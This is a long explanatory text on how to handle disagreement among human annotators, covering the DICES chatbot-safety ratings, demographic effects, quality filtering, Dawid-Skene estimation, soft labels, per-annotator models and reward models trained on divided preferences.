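In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues collected 40 ratings for each of 990 chatbot conversations. On about a quarter of the conversations, "safe" and "unsafe" each received between 15 and 25 votes. The researchers point out that a project with the usual three to five annotators could easily miss that much disagreement.

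More annotators per post usually means fewer posts. With money for 5,000 labels, the company could get five opinions on each of 1,000 posts or 100 opinions on each of 50. The first plan is better for estimating how often users find posts hateful in general, and the second for learning how they divide over a particular post. Comparing groups costs more, because the margins in the table then apply to each group separately. An estimate within 10 points for each of five groups would take about 500 people per post. (Comparing two models on such labels requires a different calculation.)

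If the same 100 people label all 50 posts, the errors across posts are also linked. For most of the posts, a panel that happens to be a little stricter than the population will overstate the share of people who would say "hateful", and adding more posts won't correct this.

### What DICES collected

Few projects have asked as many people about each item as DICES. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. For one part, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations. The researchers later excluded 19 of them for poor work, leaving 104. For the other part, 173 people in the United States and India rated 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each.

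Annotators of the 350 conversations answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, on topics such as harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation. A "yes" to any question made that annotator's overall rating "unsafe", so two people who both rated a reply "unsafe" may have objected to different things. About 60% of the overall ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

A safety expert had also labelled each of the 350 conversations. The crowd's majority label differed from the expert's on 34% of them, and in most of these cases the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe". This would suggest that the crowd needed training if the project were prescriptive, but in a survey it suggests that the expert applied a stricter standard than most annotators would choose.

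*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which the user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 104 annotators, 61 rated this unsafe, 35 rated it safe and 8 were unsure. Among Black annotators, 70% rated it unsafe (16 of 23), compared with 36% of White annotators (9 of 25). The researchers suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans explains the difference.

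That explanation is plausible, but with groups this small the true gap could be anywhere from about 7 to 60 points. The researchers also picked this conversation as an illustration, and among 350 conversations chance alone could produce a few gaps this large. Oesterling and colleagues also found that some DICES annotators rated the user's message when they should have rated the reply. That mistake would be hard to detect here, since a person could say "unsafe" because of the user's remark or because the chatbot was so cheerful about it.

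The overall vote also depends on who was on the panel. The DICES team aimed for equal numbers from several ethnic groups, which is sensible for comparing groups but doesn't match the US population. If each group voted as it did but the panel were 60% White, 13% Black and 27% everyone else, roughly the make-up of the United States, the share saying "unsafe" would fall from 59% to 48%, which is no longer a majority.

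### How much the groups differed

One conversation can't show whether groups differ in general, so Homan and colleagues fitted *multilevel models* to 252 people's ratings of all 1,340 conversations. These models give each annotator and each conversation a separate baseline, which makes it less likely that one very strict person or one shocking conversation will be mistaken for a group difference.

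Neither race nor gender had a clear effect by itself, but some combinations of the two did. East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were less likely than White annotators to rate one "safe". Age also had a strong effect in the models, but the paper is inconsistent about its direction. One passage says that older annotators gave fewer "safe" ratings, and another says that younger ones were more likely to answer "unsafe".

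Some of the most striking results come from very few annotators. In the models, the estimated chance that Indigenous annotators would call a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, compared with a rise of 11 points for White annotators. But the dataset had only ten Indigenous annotators. Homan and colleagues also estimate that Indigenous annotators with no more than a high-school education were 3.12 times as likely as White annotators to report unsafe content, but the interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, which is compatible with a huge difference or none.

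Including combinations of characteristics also did little to improve the models' overall fit. With all the data, the models explained 60.4% of the variation with or without the combinations.

*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) uses chance-corrected scores to compare how much the 104 annotators agreed with members of their own group and with everyone else.

| Group | People | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else |
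|---|---|---|---|
| Latine | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 |
| Black | 23 | 0.193 | 0.181 |
| White | 25 | 0.145 | 0.159 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 |

Every score in the table is low. Latine annotators agreed with each other slightly more than with outsiders, while White annotators agreed with each other slightly less than with outsiders. The scores are too low to justify speaking of "the Black view" or "the White view" of chatbot safety.

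Here race mattered by itself and age did not, the reverse of the multilevel models' results. But the methods measure different things. A multilevel model can detect that a group is stricter on average, while Prabhakaran and colleagues tested whether its members object to the same conversations. A group could be stricter without its members agreeing on what to object to. The multilevel models also used data from the other 990 conversations and from more annotators.

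### The dispute over demographic groups

Researchers disagree about how much to use such groups. Some argue that an overall majority hides patterns that appear only when the ratings are broken down by group. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi and colleagues recruited 637 people to rate images, in 30 roughly equal groups by age, gender and ethnicity. They then simulated safety reviews by panels of five. Of the 450 images about bias, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 that panels drawn from everyone else passed as safe.

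The researchers kept only results that recurred in at least half of 100 simulations, but this is a weak safeguard against chance. Each image had about 32 ratings, so the simulations kept drawing on the same roughly six people in each ethnic group. The researchers had also chosen images on which earlier labels were split, where a small difference can reverse the verdict. Running the simulation with randomly formed groups would show how many of the 24 to 28 images could be explained by chance.

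An average can also make a language model look like a good substitute for people when the model matches some groups less well. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) propose a test that replaces one human label per item with a model's label and checks that agreement doesn't fall by more than a small margin. The replaced label comes from the whole pool of annotators, so a model can pass even if it disagrees with a smaller group. For projects that need a model to match each group, Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately within each one.

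Sceptics answer that a person's group is a very weak predictor of how they will label an item. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) reports that background characteristics explained between 1.4% and 10.6% of the variation in labels across ten datasets. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict individual annotators' labels on five tasks, one of which used DICES. Including an annotator's age, gender, race and education in the input helped a little if that person's labels were in the training data. Including the person's identity code helped much more. For people whose labels were not in the training data, the demographic details made almost no difference.

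Orlikowski and colleagues also found that the small improvement was mainly for annotators with a unique combination of characteristics, which the model could use to identify them. The model had learned how these individuals label, and hardly anything about people of their age or race.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, report mixed evidence on how useful annotators' demographics are. In three datasets, no single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation among people's labels for the same item, and in DICES the maximum was 1.7%. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups. Demographic details didn't help trained models predict individuals' labels, but they reduced the models' error in predicting a group's average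 label, and reduced it further for the whole population's average.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to averaging. Each label reflects a small group tendency and a large amount of personal variation. In an average of 100 people, the personal variation mostly cancels out and the group tendency remains. This makes sense, but part of the improvement may have a simpler cause. A model that sees only the post may give the same yes or no for every annotator. Different profiles make its answers vary, so their average can come closer to a real split even if the model knows little about the groups.

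Much of the dispute comes from describing the same difference in two ways. Suppose 56.5% of one group call a post hateful, and 43.5% of another group of the same size do. The two majorities disagree, which matters a lot to a company writing a policy. Yet group membership explains only 1.7% of the variation in labels, and guessing each person's label from their group would be wrong more than 43% of the time. Even in the lynching-tree conversation, guessing "unsafe" for every Black annotator and "not unsafe" for every White one would be wrong for 16 of the 48.

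In their survey of research on disagreement, Xu and Jurgens warn against the *ecological fallacy*, which means drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages. Oesterling and colleagues found that most groups in DICES objected to some replies that the overall majority accepted, but they also say that nobody should use such findings to predict an individual's decisions. So the forum company can report that 16 of 23 Black annotators found a reply unsafe, but it shouldn't fill in a missing label based on a person's race or ask one Black annotator to speak for the whole group.

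The company still has reasons to recruit people who are harder to find. It can't know that two groups agree until it has asked both, and Fleisig and colleagues argue that people from different backgrounds should have a say even if they often agree.

Other characteristics may divide people more than the standard ones do. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about US elections, political ideology had the strongest link to how people labelled speculation. But the labels came from just 34 workers, so a few individuals' habits could look like an effect of ideology. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how they label. That would separate people who like puns from people who like slapstick without anyone asking their age, but it could also group careless workers together and mistake their errors for a shared point of view.

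### Checking quality without punishing dissent

The company still has to exclude people who didn't read the posts. It can check whether people paid attention, understood the question and gave the same answer when asked it again. It can't identify careless people by their disagreement with the majority, because that would also exclude anyone with an unusual opinion.

The company can check for inattention by looking for people who work implausibly fast or give every item the same label. The DICES team did both, counting how often each person took less than a half, a third or a quarter of the median time. The company can also mix in a few control items on which no attentive person could reasonably differ. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of a painting of a bird, which an annotator might label "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". A borderline post like "Send the whole lot of them home"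 would be useless as a control item.

Repeating items shows whether people have a settled view, but the number of changed answers needs to be judged against the number of questions. In a study by Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 19 people took part in two rounds four months apart, and the researchers report with concern that 11 of them contradicted themselves at least ten times. Each conversation came with 25 questions, so ten changed answers could all come from one conversation. It is more worrying that one person changed 3,199 answers.

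Questions that check whether annotators understand the task should not depend on their opinions. Before the DICES annotators began, the researchers could have shown them a vile message from a user followed by a polite refusal, and asked which one they were supposed to rate. Anyone who chose the user's message would have needed to go over the instructions again. The forum company could ask its annotators whether they should give their own view or apply the forum's rules.

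Even when a project sets out to collect differing opinions, its checks for unreliable annotators can favor agreement without anyone noticing. Homan and colleagues say they treated an unusually high rate of disagreement with others as one sign that an annotator was unreliable. They inspected those annotators' answers by hand before removing anyone, which makes the practice less harmful, but people with unusual views still faced more scrutiny than those who agreed with the majority.

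Filters can also change the makeup of a panel. The 19 people removed from the main DICES panel included 14 of its 61 men, 5 of its 62 women, and none of its 22 Latine members. The men may have been less careful, but researchers who compare groups should report how many people they removed from each and whether the results change when those people are put back. Aroyo and colleagues published the ratings of the people they excluded, so others can check this.

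## Turning several labels into training data

The forum company has ten labels for "Send the whole lot of them home" and wants to train a *classifier*, a model that sorts posts into categories. Training adjusts the model until its output for each post is close to a target, so the company has to turn the ten labels into one. It can reduce them to a single label, use the seven-to-three split as the target, or train the model to predict each annotator's label and then combine the predictions.

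### Majority vote

The simplest way to combine labels is to keep the one that most annotators chose. This works well if the question has a right answer and the annotators make unrelated mistakes. Five such annotators who are each right 80% of the time will produce a correct majority 94% of the time.

It works less well when annotators apply different standards and each labels only some of the posts. If two posts contain the same insult, a mostly strict panel may call one hateful while a mostly lenient panel calls the other harmless. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) points out that the classifier then has to learn from contradictory labels, even though every annotator may have been consistent.

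Majority vote also counts a careless annotator's label as much as a careful one's. To weight the votes, the company needs to know which annotators are reliable, but it usually has no answer key to check their labels against.

### Estimating who is reliable

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced this problem with patient records. Several doctors had taken a history from the same patient, their records differed, and nobody knew the true answers. Knowing the answers would have revealed each doctor's error rates, and knowing the error rates would have helped to work out the answers. Their method starts with a guess and improves both estimates in turn:

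1. For each item, take the share of votes for each label as a rough probability that the label is true.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate how common each label is and how often each annotator gets it wrong.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probabilities for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

As a small example of step 2, suppose three posts have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 of being hateful, and Maria flagged the first two. The method estimates that she flags (0.9 + 0.8)/(0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3), or 85%, of hateful posts. The posts' probabilities of being harmless are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, so the method estimates that she flags (0.1 + 0.2)/(0.1 + 0.2 + 0.7), or 30%, of harmless posts.

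In step 3, suppose Ana is right 90% of the time, while Ben and Tom are each right 60% of the time. Half of all posts are hateful. Ana calls a post hateful, and Ben and Tom say it isn't. If the post is hateful, the chance of these three votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is harmless, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that the post is hateful is therefore

0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.80

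So Ana's vote outweighs the other two, but the result also depends on how common hateful posts are. If only 10% of posts were hateful, the same three votes would give a probability of 0.31.

The method keeps separate error rates for each true label, which lets it use biased annotators. If Maria flags 95% of hateful posts and 40% of harmless ones, a "hateful" from her multiplies the odds that a post is hateful by only about 2.4, but a "not hateful" divides them by 12. Passonneau and Carpenter show in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that a label has no effect if it comes from someone who clicks "hateful" equally often on hateful and harmless posts. They used the method to label word meanings, with up to 25 crowdworkers per item, at less than half the cost of trained annotators. Most of the resulting labels had a high estimated probability, even for words on which the trained annotators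 had agreed poorly.

Those probabilities depend on two assumptions. One is that annotators make their mistakes independently. Suppose a company uses three copies of a language model that is right 80% of the time, and they always give the same answer. Given 80% accuracy for each copy, the method would put the probability that the answer is right at 98%, when it is still 80%.

The other assumption is that every item has one true label. Xu and Jurgens note that such models therefore attribute disagreement to unreliable annotators rather than to ambiguous items.

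### What happens to a consistent minority

Suppose eight annotators regard calls for deportation as hateful and two regard them as harsh politics. They label 100 posts, and the two differ from the eight on 30 of them. The method will treat the majority's label as true and estimate that the two are right only 70% of the time, even though they may have applied their own standard perfectly. If they differed on 50 posts, it would rate them about as accurate as a coin toss.

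In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated this situation with 150 annotators, 80% of them in a majority group and 20% in a minority. Each of 500 items received five labels. As the share of items that divided the groups grew, majority vote, Dawid and Skene's model and three related methods still recovered the majority's opinion but missed the minority's increasingly often.

This was bound to happen because, with two possible labels and one answer per item, a method that gets the majority's view right on a divisive item must get the minority's wrong. The simulation is more informative about the alternative that Ivey and colleagues propose, which estimates one true label per group. Their method recovered most of the minority's labels and still detected careless work. Its estimates of annotators' reliability correlated at 0.81 with their actual reliability, compared with 0.58 for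 MACE, a similar method that assumes a single truth.

But the simulated people fitted the method's assumptions, because everyone in a group held the same opinion whenever they paid attention. People in real demographic groups often disagree with each other, as the low agreement within groups in DICES showed, so one label per group would erase most of the disagreement, just as a single majority label does.

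### Training on the split itself

The soft label for the forum post is 0.7 "hateful" and 0.3 "not hateful". Training usually minimizes the *cross-entropy* between the label and the model's prediction:

cost = −Σ p_c × log(q_c)

Here p_c is the share of annotators who chose label c, q_c is the probability that the model gives to c, and log is the natural logarithm. If the model predicts 0.70 for "hateful", the cost is −(0.7 × log 0.70 + 0.3 × log 0.30) = 0.61. A majority label sets p to 1 for "hateful" and 0 for "not hateful", which changes which prediction costs least:

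| Predicted probability of "hateful" | Cost against the soft label | Cost against the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.01 |

With the soft label, the best possible prediction is 0.70. The remaining loss of 0.61 comes from the split among annotators, and no prediction can remove it. If the model is trained on the majority label instead, its loss keeps falling as its prediction approaches certainty.

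A model trained on majority labels won't necessarily reach 0.99 on a divisive post, because it also learns from similar posts whose votes went the other way. Suppose the company has many almost identical posts, each of which 60% of its users would call hateful. With five annotators per post, about 68% of these posts will get the label "hateful", so the model will learn to predict roughly 0.68. With 101 annotators per post, it will learn to predict about 0.98. Soft labels average 0.60 in both cases. So with majority vote, adding annotators can make the model more overconfident about opinions.

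The company could also train the model on individual votes, showing it the post seven times as "hateful" and three times as "not hateful". The average training loss is the same as with the soft label. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) compared the two approaches on photographs. The results matched when they had every annotator's vote, but training on single votes worked better when they had only a few votes per photograph. They recommend cycling through the votes, one per pass over the data, as a practical default.

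### Where soft labels help

One early experiment, *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), used photographs that had each been sorted into one of ten categories by about 50 people. Later researchers questioned what its gains in accuracy showed, because collecting 50 labels per photograph also corrects some wrong labels in the original dataset, which alone could improve a model.

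Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the two effects. They recruited 480 people to relabel images of digits, with about six people per image. Some of the digits were ordinary handwriting. Others were synthetic images that blended two digits, and for about a third of these the new majority differed from the original label. The researchers trained models on the original labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels. These are the results for their most capable model, on images that divided the annotators:

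| Training labels | Accuracy, handwritten | Distance from people's votes, handwritten | Accuracy, synthetic | Distance from people's votes, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.9% | 2.21 | 56.3% | 1.61 |
| New majority | 73.7% | 1.66 | 60.7% | 0.91 |
| Soft | 76.6% | 0.67 | 65.1% | 0.48 |

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the part of the cross-entropy that a perfect prediction would remove. Correcting the labels accounted for about half of the gain in accuracy on the synthetic images and none of it on the handwritten ones. Soft labels added 3 to 4 points in both cases, but they mainly brought the model's probabilities closer to people's votes. Six labels per image were enough for this. The models were small and the task was simple, so the gains may be larger or smaller on forum posts.

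Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared soft and majority labels on three harder tasks:

| Task | Labels per item | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, soft | KL divergence, majority | KL divergence, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical relation between sentences | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| Politeness | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
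| Hard photographs | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Soft labels improved accuracy on one task and made no clear difference on the other two. The researchers report that KL divergence fell by 32% on average, but the falls calculated from their own figures are 13%, 16% and 32%, an average of about 20%. Some reduction is also unsurprising, since training on soft labels minimizes KL divergence.

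Soft labels can help more with rare categories that majority vote tends to remove. In Pastor and Oostdijk's data on arguments with missing parts, annotators disagreed most about arguments that were only implied, and majority vote often turned these into "no argument". A model trained on soft labels found 70.6% of the implied arguments, compared with 60.8% for a model trained on majority labels. The two models also used different training objectives, so the soft labels may not account for the whole improvement. A model that finds more arguments may also raise more false alarms.

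Soft labels are less useful for predicting which posts will divide people. *What Majority Labels Hide*, a study of sexism in Arabic comments, tested whether soft-label models could rank disputed comments above unanimous ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models beat a simple word-count method by only 0.01 to 0.08. Soft labels had a larger effect on which comments the models matched annotators on than on how closely the models matched annotators overall. If the company mainly wants to send divisive posts to a human moderator, it may need a separate model trained to predict disagreement.

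### Predicting each annotator

A soft label records that three people dissented but not whether the same three dissent every time. An *annotator-specific model* keeps this information. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues built an early version with BERT, a small language model that turns a post into a list of numbers. They added a separate output, or "head", for each annotator. They trained each head on the posts its annotator had labelled, and the shared BERT model on all the posts. To produce a single answer, they took the majority of the heads' predictions.

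They tested it on 27,665 social media posts labelled for hate speech. Only about three of the 18 annotators had labelled each post, so the model in effect predicted the missing labels. Its F1 score for predicting the majority label was 59.5 out of 100, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. Using 18 separate models took much longer to train and scored only 53.5, because some annotators had labelled too few posts to train a model on.

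The same problem appeared in a second dataset, on emotions in Reddit posts. With all 82 annotators, the annotator-specific model did better on two emotions and worse on four. With only the 53 who had each supplied more than 1,000 labels, it did better on four and worse on two, though most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The heads' predictions were more useful as a warning, because when they disagreed, the human annotators had often disagreed too, and the model's final answer was more likely to be wrong.

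Grouping annotators is one way to cope with sparse labels. *Beyond Majority Voting* reports that modelling groups of annotators who label alike worked better than both majority vote and one model per annotator.

### The 2025 shared task

The largest recent comparison is the third Learning with Disagreements competition, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025). Research teams trained systems on the same data, and the organizers scored them on hidden labels. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for up to four datasets. They could predict the split of votes on each item, each annotator's own label, or both.

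| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Error of the best system on individual labels | Error when always giving the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony, yes or no, in nine languages | 18,778 | 506 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Similarity of two questions, rated −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Logical relation between sentences (VariErr) | 500 | 4 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

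For ratings, the error is the average distance between the predicted rating and the annotator's, as a share of the scale. For irony, it is the share of wrong labels. VariErr uses a version of this measure that allows several labels per item.

The three best systems overall predicted each annotator's labels first and then added up the predictions to get the split. The winner was a large language model that received examples of each annotator's earlier labels. Its makers tested the system with parts removed and found that these examples were decisive on every dataset, while demographic details made almost no difference.

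This is good evidence for modelling annotators, but the approach doesn't reliably help. Two other teams that modelled annotators finished below the simple baseline on both tasks. On irony, a team that used no information about annotators tied for first place at predicting how annotators split. The large gains in the table come from the two datasets with only four annotators, who had labelled everything and explained their choices. The top systems used those explanations, which a company wouldn't have for a new post.

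Every annotator in the hidden test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition measured how well a system can predict the labels those annotators would give new items. A forum company usually wants to know how its other users would vote, which Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge they didn't test.

### The boundary between hateful and offensive

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) compared all three approaches on one dataset and found that none was best overall. The dataset, HateXplain, contains 20,148 social media posts, each labelled by three crowdworkers as hateful, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on about half of them. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, the only labels they chose were "hateful" and "offensive". The researchers trained one BERT model on majority labels, another on soft labels, and a third with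 a separate head for each of 106 annotators. They averaged the heads' probabilities to get the third model's final answer.

| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Annotator-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on hateful/offensive disputes | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Average confidence in wrong answers on those disputes | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

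Accuracy on disputed posts fell by 22 points for the first two models and by 28 for the annotator-specific one. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no training method can recover what majority vote discards, and that the fix has to come before training, for instance by replacing the labels "offensive" and "hateful" with a scale of harm.

The fall in accuracy is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because accuracy appears to be measured against the majority label. When three annotators split two to one, chance partly determines which label gets the majority. If the wider population divides 60 to 40 on a post, a fourth annotator would match the majority of those three only 52% of the time. If it divides 75 to 25, the figure is 62.5%. A model that scores 58% on such posts may be doing about as well as another annotator would.

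This scoring also doesn't measure the model's confidence, which is what soft labels are meant to change. A two-to-one soft label has the same top choice as the majority label, so there is little reason to expect the model's top choice to change. Its confidence did fall, but a model that was less confident about everything would show the same fall, so the company would also want to check how confident the model was when it was right.

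The annotator-specific model had other disadvantages. Some heads had as few as 50 training posts, and averaging 106 heads merges the opinions the model had kept separate, as Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge. Its accuracy on disputed posts whose majority label was "offensive" dropped to 24.5%, about half that of the other two models. On this evidence, a company with three labels per post and many occasional annotators shouldn't expect much from modelling each annotator separately.

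Fairness is another reason to keep the votes, besides accuracy. In *On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness*, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026) compared majority labels with a range of methods that train on label variation. They found that these methods made models fairer in certain configurations, even without any step designed to reduce bias. The same team's *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (2026) starts from the observation that it is still unsettled which of these methods works best.

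### When the spread is mostly error

Soft labels include annotators' mistakes as well as their opinions. Suppose every attentive annotator calls a post hateful, but 20% of the annotators click at random. The soft label will be about 0.90, and the model will learn uncertainty that no annotator had. If the careless annotators always click "not hateful", the soft label will be 0.80. The model will still choose the right label, but if the company automatically removes only posts that score above 0.95, this one will stay up. With majority vote, the careless clicks would not have changed the label.

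An annotator-specific model has a similar weakness, because it can learn a careless annotator's habits as if they were a point of view. In both cases, the company needs to deal with errors before training.

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the methods used to weight votes can also find careless annotators. It used DICES and a survey of crowdworkers' opinions, because earlier researchers had already identified the unreliable participants in both (40 of 207 in the survey). The team ranked everyone by MACE, by a score that grew out of Aroyo and Welty's research, and by average kappa with the other annotators, then removed people from the bottom up.

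On the survey, removing respondents never made the classification of people more accurate. On DICES, MACE and kappa helped slightly when the researchers removed only the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% of annotators. Beyond about 5%, every method moved the average labels further from those of the genuine annotators, because it removed people who merely disagreed.

The methods failed partly because they are designed for careless people who answer at random. Most of the unreliable participants labelled much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer. Someone who always clicks "safe" will agree with the majority on most conversations. But the DICES team had specifically looked for people who repeated one answer, so this pattern may partly reflect how the team identified unreliable participants. When labels are opinions, the company should remove people based on their labels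 alone only in extreme cases.

### Choosing by the cause of disagreement

The method should follow from why the annotators differ:

| Why labels differ | What to train on |
|---|---|
| Slips and careless work | Corrected labels or a majority vote. With many labels per annotator, Dawid and Skene's model |
| An unclear rule | One label per item, collected again under the revised rule |
| Missing context | New labels made with the context, if the classifier will have it too. Otherwise soft labels |
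| Lasting doubt about a fact | A probability for each answer, checked against better evidence where possible |
| Different opinions | Soft labels to predict how people divide. An annotator-specific model to predict who thinks what, if each person has labelled many items |
| No settled view | Soft labels with less weight, or nothing |

Dawid and Skene's probabilities and soft labels mean different things, although a company can train on either with the same formula. A probability of 0.80 from Dawid and Skene's model means that the post has an estimated 80% chance of being hateful, while a soft label of 0.80 means that four in five annotators called it hateful. The company wants the probability for a question of fact and the soft label for a question of opinion.

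Annotators disagree for several reasons in most datasets, so the company should correct careless mistakes and fix its rules before deciding what to do with the remaining differences. If it is enforcing a policy, it should then train on one label per post, even where annotators privately disagree with the policy. If it is predicting its users' reactions, it should train on the share of annotators who chose each label.

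## Training on preferences that people do not share

Unlike a classifier, a chatbot writes its own answers, and nobody can list the right answer to every question in advance. Developers therefore train chatbots partly on comparisons between answers. Suppose the forum company adds a chatbot, and a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. The company shows ten annotators two possible answers, one of 53 words and one of 356, and seven prefer the shorter one.

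### From votes to a chatbot

Annotators compare many pairs of answers like these. The developer then trains a *reward model* to predict which answer people will choose. The reward model gives each answer a score, called its reward, and the developer tunes the language model to produce answers with high rewards.

Most reward models turn scores into predictions with the *Bradley-Terry formula*:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

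Here r_A and r_B are the two rewards, and the predicted probability depends only on the gap between them. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 2.2 gives 90%, and a gap of 4.6 gives 99%. To match the seven in ten annotators who chose the short answer, the gap should be log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

If the company trains on all ten votes, the loss is −0.7 log P − 0.3 log(1 − P), as with soft labels for a classifier, and it is lowest at a gap of 0.85. If the company keeps only the majority's choice, the loss is −log P, which is 0.36 at that gap, 0.05 at a gap of 3 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. This loss keeps falling as the gap grows and never reaches zero, so training on the majority label always pushes the gap up. In practice, other pairs and the end of training limit how far the gap grows.

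Tuning favours whichever answer has the higher reward, so even a gap of exactly 0.85 doesn't necessarily produce a chatbot that gives the short answer 70% of the time. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour. Under the standard penalty, with weight β, ideal tuning multiplies the odds of the short answer by e^(0.85/β). If the model used to give both answers equally often, the odds of the short answer become 70 to 30 when β is 1, but about 4,800 to 1 when β is 0.1. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, describe this loss of minority answers as preference collapse.

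### What a gap of zero can mean

If the annotators had split five to five, the best-fitting gap between the scores would be zero, as it would if all ten had thought the answers equally good and picked one because the form required it. With one score per answer, the reward model can't represent the difference between disagreement and indifference.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) derives the Bradley-Terry formula from the assumption that annotators' personal biases have the same spread for every question and every answer. A model with this assumption can't represent people differing more over one pair of answers than another, except by shrinking the gap between the answers' scores.

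The problem starts in the data, as Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* When votes are anonymous and annotators must pick a side, even an unlimited number of votes reveals only the overall percentage. At least three kinds of group could split 50 to 50:

| Group | People who change their answer when asked again | People who choose "no preference" if they can |
|---|---|---|
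| Everyone wavers between the two answers | 50% | None |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | None | None |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | Everyone |

A developer can tell the three groups apart by repeating questions and offering a "no preference" option. Repeating questions alone doesn't separate the first group from the third, and the option alone doesn't separate the first from the second. Saravanan and colleagues suggest asking for more information or abstaining when many people have no preference, personalizing when few have no preference but people hold firmly to different answers, and treating the disagreement as noise otherwise.

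The proof assumes that people without a preference toss a fair coin when forced to choose. Applying the rule to each pair would also take many votes. The tests used only simulated data, with 512 ordinary votes per comparison plus up to 64 repeats and 64 votes with the extra option. A developer with four votes per pair could more realistically estimate these quantities for a whole type of question than for each pair.

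### Why people choose different answers

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets of mostly real user requests. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs and said whether their preference was strong or slight. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer in about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the difference between the scores as a preference.

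A pair counted as diverging if annotators favoured different answers and at least one preference was strong. That was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the annotators did different tasks.

The researchers examined 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three researchers then assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each dataset, and agreed with a kappa of just under 0.6.

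| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": one answer describes the server, the other imitates its command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | The two answers about necklaces | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A list or a set of headings to compare two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Taste in writing | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
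| Technical level | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | One answer rejects physical punishment for pets, the other lists acceptable ways | 16% | 0% |
| The model's abilities | One answer says a garbled sum can't be evaluated, the other tries | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of challenging the claim that Latinos are privileged | 20% | 0% |
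| Errors in the answers | Two answers that each name the wrong algorithm | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes. The samples are small, so the larger figures have margins of error of around 10 points, but length is the most common cause in both datasets.

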